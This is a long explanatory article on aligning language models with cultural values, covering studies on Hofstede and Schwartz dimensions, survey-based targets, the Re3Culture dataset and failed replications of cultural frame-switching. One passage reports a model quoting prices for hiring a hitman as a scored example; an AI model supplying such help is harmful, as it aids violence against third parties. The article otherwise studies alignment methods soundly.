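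GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were trained on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each, based on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each round of training favoured one end of one dimension, such as collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side almost every time on dilemmas that were not in the training data. With more training, models trained towards collectivism increasingly chose the collectivist action even when the prompt told them to put individual autonomy first.

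The models seemed to have lost the ability to identify what the other side would choose. Their ability to tell which of the two actions expressed a given value fell at about the same rate as their ability to follow instructions. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models only to identify the matching action. Both abilities recovered from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt named no value. The prompts for the two abilities had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

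The loss was slower when models could answer in their own words. Some models that no longer picked the individualist option could still argue for it, although this ability also declined with further training. A user would therefore probably notice the problem later than the multiple-choice results suggest.

The mathematics of a common training method shows how a small preference can become a nearly fixed answer. The method rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If every response on one side earns Δ more reward than every response on the other, with equal rewards within each side, the best solution is:

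new odds = old odds × exp(β × Δ)

Here a larger β means a weaker penalty. If a model starts out evenly divided and β × Δ is 3, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 20:1, and the model chooses the favoured side 95% of the time, even if nobody believes that 95% is the right share.

Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty when the mix of views moves away from a target that the developer chooses. The best share for each view is then proportional to:

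(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the second penalty. With a 50–50 target and α at 0.5, the 95–5 split becomes about 81–19. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one dimension while training strengthened a preference on another. The developer still has to choose the target, and survey proportions are only one option.

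### Where people agree more than models

Models don't always agree with each other more than people do. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory, a method that anthropologists developed in the 1980s to find out whether a group shares a set of answers when no answer key exists. In their version, it works in four steps:

1. Correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's.
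2. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. The larger its share, the stronger the consensus.
3. Score each respondent by how strongly their answers are related to the pattern. The theory calls this cultural competence.
4. Average the group's answers, giving more weight to respondents with higher scores.

Pothugunta and Lalor did this for ten countries and 12 subjects in the WVS. For each country, they compared people's answers with 60 sets of model answers, from ten models with six prompts each. The table shows four subjects, averaged over the five less ethnically diverse countries (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). The last column is the share of agreement that the main pattern explains among models, minus the same share among people.

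| Subject | Questions on which the two consensus answers match | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 0.12 |
| Religion | 80% | 0.18 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 |

The models agreed with each other more than people do on religion, corruption, and science and technology. Their answers mostly matched people's shared answers on religion and corruption, but often missed them on science and technology. The models agreed much less than people do on happiness. They also agreed less than people do on ethical norms, in both the less and the more ethnically diverse countries.

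These results describe a mixed group of models, ranging from small Qwen models to GPT-4o, so they don't show how much any one model's answers vary. A different selection of models could agree with each other more or less. The competence score is also a problem for divided societies because it ignores whether a respondent's relationship to the main pattern is positive or negative. Someone who consistently answers the opposite way can therefore count as highly competent.

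### Country compared with income, education and religion

If people within a country differ so much, researchers also need to know which of them a model resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, in English and without a persona, and used its most common answer to each. They left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. They then gave each respondent an alignment score for each model, based on how close the respondent's answers were to the model's.

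Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. These shares are larger than Hofstede's 4.2% partly because each score combines many questions, which cancels out some of the individual variation.

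The models matched Sweden best and Bulgaria worst, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap between social groups was 0.05, with Protestants matched best and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians worst. The models also matched richer and more educated people better. These social differences could have explained the gaps between countries if, for example, poorly matched countries had more people on low incomes. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The gaps between countries hardly changed.

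Some of the scores may reflect how people use rating scales. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average alignment, 0.745, but also tended to choose the middle of the scale. Such a model will seem closest to people who give moderate answers, whatever their values. The researchers checked and found that this could not explain the main patterns, though it might affect some of them.

The choice of questions mattered more. On the 21 portraits of Schwartz's questionnaire alone, country explained much less than on the full set for most of the models, and less than the social characteristics did. The full set also includes questions on topics such as gay rights, climate change and trust in the United Nations, where national politics and media probably influence people's answers. Wightman and colleagues therefore think both sides of the dispute over national culture are partly right. Country matters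 a good deal for opinions on public questions and usually less for the general goals that Schwartz's theory describes.

Country and 15 social characteristics together explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation in how well a model's answers matched a person's own, depending on the model. A developer who knew all of these facts about a user would still be unable to predict most of that variation.

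## Schwartz's values as a target, tested against concrete decisions

If a developer can infer so little from a user's country and social background, they could ask people about their values directly and train the model to act on the answers. Schwartz's theory suits this purpose because it describes individuals and uses the same ten values everywhere. But a profile of someone's values is a useful target only if the model can use it to determine which value should come first when that person brings a particular problem.

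### A character as a point in space

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposes using Schwartz's ten values as a target for AI behaviour. At the time, developers mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and defined harm through lists of things to avoid, such as insults, discrimination and leaks of private information. Such a list doesn't cover a risk until someone adds it, and it gives little guidance where cultures legitimately differ. *Value FULCRA* instead scores every response on each of the ten values: +1 if the response clearly expresses the value, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if there is no obvious connection.

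One example is a question about how much hitmen cost. A model that warned the user that hiring one is illegal, and offered help to anyone in danger, scored +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. A model that quoted prices scored −1 on conformity and security, but +1 on achievement because it completed the task.

The ten scores place each response at a point in a ten-dimensional space, and training moves responses closer to the point that represents the character the developer wants. In an invented example with only three values, a user has a job offer abroad, but their parents want them to stay. Target 1 is 0.5 for self-direction, 0.2 for conformity and 0.9 for benevolence. Target 2 is −0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for the same values in that order.

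| Reply | Self-direction | Conformity | Benevolence | Distance from target 1 | Distance from target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job, it's your life | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| Stay, as your parents ask | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1.70 | 0.55 |
| Take the job, and plan with your parents how to support them | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.55 | 1.70 |

For the third reply and target 1, the differences are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.30, and the square root of that is 0.55. Training towards target 1 therefore favours the third reply, and training towards target 2 favours the second. The developer can change the model's character by changing only the target's numbers.

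Yao and colleagues suggest that experts could choose the target values, a developer could calculate them from a country's answers in the European Social Survey, or users could supply them by filling in a questionnaire about themselves. They also found that safe and unsafe responses lay in largely separate regions of the value space. The ten values could also describe a harm missing from existing lists, such as manipulating colleagues at work. In the first version of the paper, they built the scoring system and described how the training would work. In a later version, they carried out the training under the name BaseAlign.

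In the invented example, a reply that explains how to convert miles into kilometres scores 0 on all three values, so its distance from target 1 is 1.05. Adding an irrelevant sentence about looking after one's parents would reduce that distance. The developer could avoid this by comparing the target with the average of many responses, but the target would then no longer determine what the model should tell any one user.

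### What labelling by models assumes

Distances in this space are meaningful only if the scores are right, and a model usually assigns the scores. *Value FULCRA* used GPT-4 to label 5,000 responses to 2,500 questions, most of them written by people to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each response on 58 specific items, which were then combined into the ten values. It repeated the labelling five times with different prompts, and the majority label was used. Three people with master's degrees in psychology reviewed the responses on which the five rounds disagreed most.

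Voting removes errors caused by chance differences in wording, but not a misunderstanding that all five rounds share. If GPT-4 always treats obeying one's parents as conformity, while Koreans often do it out of benevolence, the votes will agree and no reviewer will see the case. When the psychologists and GPT-4 labelled 200 responses from scratch, GPT-4's rounds agreed with each other about as well as the psychologists did (around 0.72 for the ten values), which shows that its labels were consistent but not that they were right. The psychologists agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels. Yao and colleagues take this as support for the labels, but people who start from the same draft tend to agree even if the draft is wrong.

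The researchers then trained smaller models to reproduce the labels, so that one could score new responses automatically. The best, based on Llama 2, was right 83.2% of the time. It was about 94% accurate on stimulation and hedonism, but only 63% on benevolence. Stimulation and hedonism rarely came up in the data, so a scorer that always answered "no connection" might do nearly as well on them. The benevolence figure is more informative, and with over a third of those labels wrong, the scorer is a poor guide for making a model more benevolent.

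Translating survey questions into Schwartz's terms requires similar judgements. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 242 WVS questions a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each value. A question can therefore count towards both tradition and conformity, but not more towards one than the other. Some values also seem to depend on very few questions. In the tests of how far each value could be moved, the shifts were almost exact multiples of one sixth for power and one eighth for stimulation. Scoring power from two four-option questions and stimulation from two five-option questions would produce this pattern. Stimulation ranked highest for 9 of the 12 closed models that the study examined most closely, and that result may rest on only two questions.

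Zhang and colleagues also used their scores to predict which method would need the fewest resources to move each value by a worthwhile amount: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or further pre-training. On a second dataset, their predictions were correct for 14 of 20 combinations of model and value. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting "prompt" would have been more accurate. If a prompt can move a value score so easily, the score may also be a poor guide to how the model judges cases in which nobody mentions the value.

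### Lowering one value and watching the rest

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested whether training on value ratings carries over to other judgements. They wrote 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values, such as always being eager to set high standards. They turned these into 16,000 survey-style questions and recorded how three small models rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to give questions about that value a 1 and rate the rest as before. They trained a control copy on the same questions with its original ratings unchanged.

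The training worked on the survey. The models' ratings of new descriptions of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while their ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the poster had recently got out of debt and refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled security as the main value at stake and predicted that someone committed to security would side with the poster. A model trained to give security less weight should therefore become more likely to side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of GPT-4o's labels and rated them 4.1 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.4 for which side that value supports.

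Nie and colleagues measured how much probability moved between three verdicts: the poster was wrong, was not wrong, or neither. The score adds the change in probability for the verdict that fits low commitment to the value, subtracts the change for the opposite verdict, and adds half the change for the third. If 10 percentage points move from the opposite verdict to the one that fits low commitment, the score is 20. The table shows the scores relative to the control copy for the seven values with enough posts.

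| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by posts | 2,838 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

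This is better evidence of carry-over than most studies of training on WVS answers provide. The control copy was trained on the same answer format, so the effect can't come from format alone. But most of the shifts are modest. Qwen's average of 18.5 corresponds to about 9 percentage points moving from one side to the other, and over half of that average comes from security. Without security, Qwen's average would be 9.5, slightly below Llama's 10.2.

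Conformity failed in all three models, although its survey ratings fell. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three-quarters of the conformity descriptions used words like "follow", "obey" and "rules", while descriptions of most other values more often used words like "choose" and "pursue". When they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions in more active terms, the scores became slightly positive (2.0 to 3.6). Rewriting universalism in terms of restraint had the opposite effect, and Qwen's score fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

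If rewording a value can reverse the effect of training on it, the models are evidently learning something more specific than the value. But restraint is central to Schwartz's definition of conformity, so a rewrite that omits it may no longer describe conformity.

A similar mismatch can occur when a trained value and a test measure share a name. Nie and colleagues tested two of the trained values in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that reward players for reaching goals and record any harm they do on the way. Lowering the achievement value reduced all three models' game scores, as expected. Lowering the power value raised Qwen's score and reduced the other two models' scores, with no consistent effect on harm. The training descriptions of power were mostly about legitimate authority, wealth and reputation, while the games record less legitimate forms of power-seeking.

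Cultural alignment would also need much finer adjustments than these. Nie and colleagues trained one value down to the bottom of the scale, but countries' average ratings differ far less than that. Training a value up to 6 had much weaker effects on the Reddit verdicts, partly because the models already rated most values highly.

### Questionnaire profiles and concrete cases

A target calculated from questionnaires might be wrong even if training could hit it exactly, because people who rank benevolence above conformity in general may not do so when they decide what to do about a particular parent or boss.

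Jing Yao, first author on *Value FULCRA*, later led a study that tested this assumption, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. Their answers form a dataset called Re3Culture.

Participants first completed the PVQ-21 and the VSM 2013. The researchers then gave them questions that people might plausibly ask a chatbot, collected from chat logs and other datasets. GPT-5.2 had helped filter out questions that facts alone could settle. Participants could use only questions they rated at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and realism. For each question, they chose the relevant values from a list, ranked them and wrote a response. This produced more than 6,000 records.

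A model then translated the chosen values into Schwartz's ten, so the researchers could compare each ranking with the participant's questionnaire. Suppose a woman's questionnaire puts benevolence first, self-direction second and conformity third. In a case about an ageing father, she ranks conformity first, benevolence second and self-direction third. The questionnaire correctly predicts the order of only one of the three pairs of values, benevolence above self-direction.

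Across all cases, participants' questionnaires put about 53% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The questionnaires of people with less similar profiles did worse, so the profile does contain some information about the individual, but very little in any single case.

The topic mattered more. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on average (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A single profile can't rank the two values correctly for both topics.

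Schwartz expects a value to influence action only when the situation makes it relevant, and a question about breaking the law makes conformity relevant to almost anyone, so this result does not really refute his theory. It does count against using a Schwartz value profile as a complete set of instructions, a use he never proposed.

### How much could noise explain?

The model that translated participants' values into Schwartz's terms must have made mistakes. One participant from Singapore wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation because information should be accurate and verifiable. None of Schwartz's ten values obviously fits that reason, so any translation of it is partly arbitrary.

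Random mistakes pull the measured accuracy towards 50%. If the translation reverses a share *e* of the pairs at random, then:

measured accuracy = 50% + (true accuracy − 50%) × (1 − 2*e*)

| Pairs reversed by mistake | True accuracy if 53% is measured |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 40% | 65% |

The translation would have to be close to useless to hide a strong relationship. The short questionnaire also adds errors. If the translation and the questionnaire each reversed a fifth of the pairs independently, 32% would end up reversed, and the true figure would be about 58%. But a developer has to work with the questionnaire's errors, so only the translation's errors could excuse a weak result.

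Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out, especially in the comparison between topics. If a model associates the word "law" with conformity, that alone could produce part of the reversal. Participants also chose from different lists depending on the question, so some values may have been easier to pick on some topics. But the gap on personal life choices is large, and it would be surprising if people weighed rules equally when choosing a career and when judging a crime.

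The choice of cases probably lowered the accuracy too. The researchers kept questions that allow several reasonable priorities, and participants then picked those they considered culturally distinctive. A general profile might do better on everyday questions, but it is least useful for those on which nearly everyone agrees.

### Stated values and behaviour in people

Psychologists have long known that general statements predict particular actions poorly. In 2005 David Wallace and colleagues pooled 797 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour under ordinary conditions. The correlation fell to 0.30 for difficult behaviours under strong social pressure.

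These correlations can be roughly translated into the terms of the Re3Culture test. If two measures follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the chance that they put a random pair in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

A correlation of 0.41 gives 63%, and 0.30 gives 60%. A figure of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The comparison is loose, because the meta-analysis compares people with each other and the Re3Culture test compares values within one person. Attitudes also usually concern the behaviour more directly than Schwartz's values do, so someone's opinion of giving blood should be a better predictor of whether they give blood than their general benevolence is.

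In 2003 Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared how strongly people held each of Schwartz's values with ratings of how often they behaved in ways that express it. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour, but security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social pressure was the reason, since people who don't much value conformity still follow most rules. If so, values affect behaviour least where norms are strong, and many of the questions that Re3Culture's participants chose are about family and work, where norms are often strong.

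Values that only weakly predict a person's individual decisions can still predict her overall pattern of decisions. Suppose a woman's questionnaire ranks self-direction above conformity, and she favours self-direction in 53% of cases, each independent of the others. Over 400 cases, there is about an 88% chance that she favours self-direction in more than half. A Schwartz profile may therefore describe her general tendency well, and researchers can use it to compare groups, but it gives almost no help to a chatbot that has to answer one question about her father.

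### What people prefer, endorse and expect

Developers often learn what users want by showing them two answers and asking which is better. This at least involves concrete cases, but users may prefer an answer that doesn't fit their values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people chatted with models and explained their preferences in their own words. They used only conversations about values or controversial subjects, and had a model sort the explanations.

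Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values was lower in the quarter of pairs whose answers differed most in values (10.4%) than in the two middle quarters (15.5% and 13.9%).

These figures probably understate the role of values. A religious user who prefers an answer that takes prayer seriously may well call it helpful without mentioning values. Still, a model trained on such preferences cannot distinguish answers chosen for their values from answers chosen because they were clearer.

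Another problem with asking about values directly is that people may report their own values or their community's. Re3Culture's participants answered once for themselves and once for what their community expects, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same. People may overestimate how traditional their neighbours are, or describe norms that many in the community privately no longer hold.

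A developer has to choose between targeting people's personal values and targeting social expectations. Someone planning a wedding speech needs to know what the guests expect, while someone deciding whether to marry may care more about what people like them want. National targets usually combine personal answers, since the PVQ-21 asks respondents about themselves, but a chatbot that gives advice on etiquette needs answers about what others expect.

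Demographic groups within each community differed almost as much as the communities did. On Schwartz's values, the average difference was 0.306 between groups and 0.354 between communities. Groups of a few dozen people also differ by chance, which inflates the 0.306. The four communities are all Asian, so the average difference could be higher than 0.354 between more distant cultures.

### Ranking values case by case

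Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank the relevant values in each case and to write the response that follows from them, so that the data includes their reasons as well as their answers. The Singaporean participant who wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation cared about accuracy, while a Chinese participant who gave almost the same answer cared about public safety and social order. The two would probably disagree about a true report that was likely to cause panic, but a model couldn't learn that from their answers alone.

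To test whether the rankings matter, the researchers had a model judge whether each response fitted its author's ranked values. They then swapped the top two values and had it judge again.

| Judgement | Original ranking | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Response fits the values and their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Response fits the values, order unclear | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Response conflicts with the ranking | 4.7% | 15.5% |

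The order evidently carries information, since swapping it cut clear matches by almost two-thirds. But in most cases the judge couldn't recover the order from the response, and a swap rarely produced an outright conflict. Participants also wrote each response just after ranking the values for it, so the two were likely to agree. A stronger test would use a person's rankings to predict their responses to new questions.

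There is some evidence that rankings carry over to related cases. They were most similar when two cases came from the same culture and topic. A developer might therefore collect rankings for Japanese questions about elderly parents and reuse them for similar questions, but not for questions about tax evasion.

This costs far more than a questionnaire. An hour of a participant's time, including recruitment and quality control, cost about $15 in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. If one case took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, 1,500 cases would cost $7,500 in China and $14,250 in Japan. A large company can afford that, but the dataset has more than 100 subtopics, so each community has about 15 cases per subtopic on average, too few to show how its members disagree.

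It is cheaper to have models play the participants. In Re3Culture, simulated participants varied less than real ones, and in nearly all the cultures their answers were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people valued themselves. The simulated participants also resembled adults under 45 more than older adults.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar loss of variety in a very different task. They asked readers in 14 language communities for the moral of the same 14 stories, and prompted models to answer as native speakers from the same countries. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that resembled people's, and human judges liked them. But the models' answers differed much less between languages than people's did, and expressed a narrower range of Schwartz's values.

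The human readers in that study disagreed with people from their own country almost as much as with people from other countries. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, morals written by speakers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011. The study had just three readers per story in each language, and they read machine-translated plot summaries, so it could easily have missed cultural differences. But if the pattern also holds for advice, a developer would have to collect rankings of the same case from many people in each country, which multiplies the cost again.

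## Identities that shift with the situation and values that change over time

Even a ranking made for a particular case shows only how someone weighed their values on one day and in one setting. The same woman may answer a question about her father differently among colleagues, or ten years later. Country scores have the same limitation because they assign each person to one culture and give each culture a fixed position.

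### Explaining the behaviour of fish

In 1997 the psychologist Ying-yi Hong and two colleagues showed students in Hong Kong one of three sets of pictures: Chinese icons such as the Great Wall and a dragon, American icons such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, or neutral scenes such as clouds. The students then saw a fish swimming in front of a group of others and rated why it was there on a 12-point scale, from being chased by the group (an external cause) to leading it (an internal cause). Earlier research had found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by what an individual is like, and Chinese people by the individual's surroundings.

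The students' ratings shifted towards the culture they had just seen. The same happened in a separate experiment in which students explained the fish's position in their own words. The table sets these results beside those of the first of six replications by Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?*

| Pictures shown | Average rating, 1997 | Internal explanations, 1997 | Average rating, replication | Internal explanations, replication |
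|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.28 | 52% | 8.66 | 92% |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 72% | 8.73 | 84% |
| American | 7.22 | 84% | 8.83 | 85% |

The original difference in ratings was 0.38 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random student who saw the American pictures would have about a 61% chance of giving a more internal rating than one who saw the Chinese pictures.

Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez reported a similar effect in 2000 and explained it with a theory of culture as knowledge. Living in a culture gives people a network of ideas, for example about how individuals relate to groups. Someone who has lived with two cultures has two networks and can move between them, which psychologists call frame switching. According to *How cultures move through minds*, a working paper on this theory, a network shapes how a person interprets something only if it comes to mind easily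 and applies to the matter at hand. In 2003 Hong and colleagues found the effect only when the leading fish was a different colour from the rest, presumably because the picture then clearly contrasted an individual with a group.

Language may also be a cue. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* describes Greek-English bilinguals who reported concern for a story's protagonist when they heard the story in Greek and indifference when they heard it in English.

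### Conflicting replications

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales registered their hypotheses and plans in advance and tested 2,671 people across six experiments. After the first experiment failed, they tried newer pictures, adults over 30, the fish in two colours, and materials only in English or only in Chinese. None of the experiments reproduced the effect, and in two groups of students the Chinese pictures made ratings significantly more internal. The pooled effect on ratings was 0.035 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with a margin of error of about 0.09, which rules out anything close to the original 0.38.

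Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the original effect most likely failed to replicate because Hong Kong has changed, though they call this speculative. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as broadly Chinese fell from 31.6% to 8.1%. But people over 30, many of whom grew up under British rule, didn't show the effect either. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that the original finding was a fluke, because several later studies agreed with it. Those studies are weaker evidence if journals prefer to publish successes, and large preregistered attempts to reproduce other priming effects, such as those of money, have also failed. In *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity does not affect culturally variable psychological processes*, Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017) used tasks modelled on working alone or together instead of cultural symbols,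 and found no effect in two experiments.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, got the opposite result. Among 107 Hong Kong students, the difference between the American and Chinese pictures was 1.48 standard deviations, almost four times the original effect. It was 1.06 among 272 students in mainland China, but there was no significant difference among 258 mainlanders born before China opened its economy in 1978. The researchers conclude that contact with Western culture has given young people a second cultural frame that older people lack.

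They did not preregister the study, and an effect that large from a few pictures is surprising. The students also had to name the country that each icon symbolised, so some may have guessed the purpose. The older group named the countries too, but their explanations of the fish did not change, which is evidence that guessing does not explain the whole effect. But a second measure fits the theory badly. It measured how far people see themselves as changeable and contradictory, a self-view more common in East Asia. American pictures raised the students' scores, although they should have lowered them if anything. Chinese pictures raised the scores of the older group, who should not have reacted at all.

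The claim that pictures can switch a person's cultural frame is in serious doubt, at least for Hong Kong. But the idea that people draw on more than one culture doesn't depend on that claim. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* cites research in which immigrants' patterns of emotion shifted to suit whichever of their two cultural groups they were with, and being with one's family is a much stronger cue than a picture.

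### "I am from India"

Suppose a woman in Toronto tells a chatbot that she is from India and asks whether her widowed mother should move in with her. She may see the question differently on the phone to her mother than at lunch with colleagues. If so, the model can't infer from her country of origin which view she will take, or which she would stand by later.

She may also not switch at all. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Martin and Shao that compared two kinds of multicultural people. Those who had met their second culture later in life, such as international students, explained behaviour differently after seeing Chinese cues than after seeing Australian ones. Those who had grown up with both cultures gave the same explanations after either set of cues, perhaps because they had formed a single blended outlook, which no country's average describes.

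A more basic problem is that the World Values Survey samples residents, so this woman could appear in the Canadian data but not in the Indian data. India's averages describe people who stayed, but they may still help the model guess what her mother expects, provided that it doesn't treat the mother's likely expectations as the daughter's values.

Current models may well make that mistake, because they react strongly to a named country. Jeripity Venkata put ten dilemmas to three models and found that stating the user's country in English made the advice more collectivist by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, depending on the model. These figures are rough because the comparison without a named country used only the United States. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, a similar shift in models' survey answers brought them only a little closer to people's answers, so a large change in advice doesn't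 show that it suits the user better.

The Kurds, the Sami and many communities in mainland Southeast Asia live across several states, so it is hard to assign their members to one country. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) compared models' answers to direct factual questions about such communities with their answers to open-ended ones. The models often described a community as if it belonged to a single nation, even when they had answered the factual question correctly. How often they did this varied a lot by model and by the language of the question. Adding more facts to the training data would not fix this, since the models already had the facts and didn't use them.

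### What critics would use instead

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 36% used nationality as the boundary between cultures. In their limitations sections, 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. Only 12% mentioned that culture changes while their benchmark does not.

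Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of theory and borrow one from sociolinguistics, in which people build their identities as they interact. Nationality is one layer of a person's identity, and other layers may matter only in a particular school or a single conversation. The researchers cite a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" way of talking, which could be meant to accommodate immigrant parents or, among friends, to mock. A dataset that recorded only who talks this way would not capture the difference.

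They also argue that systems which collect cultural facts from online discussions can learn only stereotypes. People in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", and other Americans know this about them. Online discussions mostly record what people say about Midwesterners, which can persist after Midwesterners themselves have changed. People still describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care and universities.

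This argument favours surveys, because interviewers ask people about themselves. It counts against using a language model to answer for a country, because the model learned about the country partly from what outsiders wrote. That may be why models told to answer as Russians began their answers with "Comrade".

Zhou and colleagues propose localisation instead of general cultural competence, borrowing the software industry's term for adapting a product to a market. The developer first specifies what the application does and who will use it, then finds out which differences between users matter for that application. For a health chatbot, how well users understand medical language may matter more than their nationality. A recipe app can safely suggest local ingredients, but a health service that adapts its advice to a patient's presumed culture may stereotype or stigmatise them. For such a service,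 Zhou and colleagues recommend cultural humility, which in the Toronto example could mean asking the woman what she and her mother want before assuming anything about Indian families.

Other critics make overlapping proposals:

- *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects to benchmarks that put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, or treat Arabic as a single Middle Eastern culture and so overlook Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. It asks for tests set in concrete situations that show where people disagree.
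- *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) suggests testing whether a model can explain the range of views within and between societies, and admits that this would be expensive.
- *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) wants communities to check the results. It keeps value surveys, but as "partial windows" onto a culture.

These are mostly arguments for a change of method, with little evidence that the new methods would give users better advice. Localisation also suits a recipe app much better than a general chatbot, which has no single purpose or audience. A developer could localise by subject, for example by studying how families in several communities discuss the care of elderly parents, but that brings back the problem of collecting many people's judgements on each subject.

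Country therefore remains in use for practical reasons. *CuBEs* (2026), a benchmark for models' behaviour, uses it to match the worldwide distribution of people, but warns that one regional baseline can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. Using country is reasonable for checking whether a model works about equally well around the world, but much harder to justify for deciding what to tell the woman in Toronto.

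### Forty countries over two decades

A country's average also changes. Hofstede expected differences between countries to take generations to shift. Those differences would last if all countries changed at the same speed, but *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites evidence that individualism has risen at very different speeds in nearly every society studied. Several former Soviet states instead moved towards traditional and survival values on the Inglehart–Welzel map after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

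Daryani and colleagues tested how well four models represent such changes by comparing their estimates with World Values Survey data from about 1999 to 2023. They used 40 countries surveyed at least three times in that period, which gave 134 combinations of country and wave. For each of the ten map questions, the models estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer. Some prompts named no country, some named a country, and some named a country and a year. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, averaged the results and placed them on the map. They weighted the components of each axis equally, so their distances cannot be compared with those on the published map.

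The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from each country's latest surveyed position. It also shows how many years behind their undated answers seemed to be, and how much of the real movement they showed for the ten countries with a clear direction of change.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Average lag | Movement shown (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
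| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 years | 68% |

Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40. When a country was named, the models did clearly better than this, and far better than the small models on which naming a country had almost no effect. Their average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors, although there is plenty of text online in their languages.

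### How far behind the models are

Daryani and colleagues measured the lag for the 36 countries that had moved noticeably. For each country, they found the wave in which its position was closest to the model's undated answer, then counted the years from that wave to the latest one.

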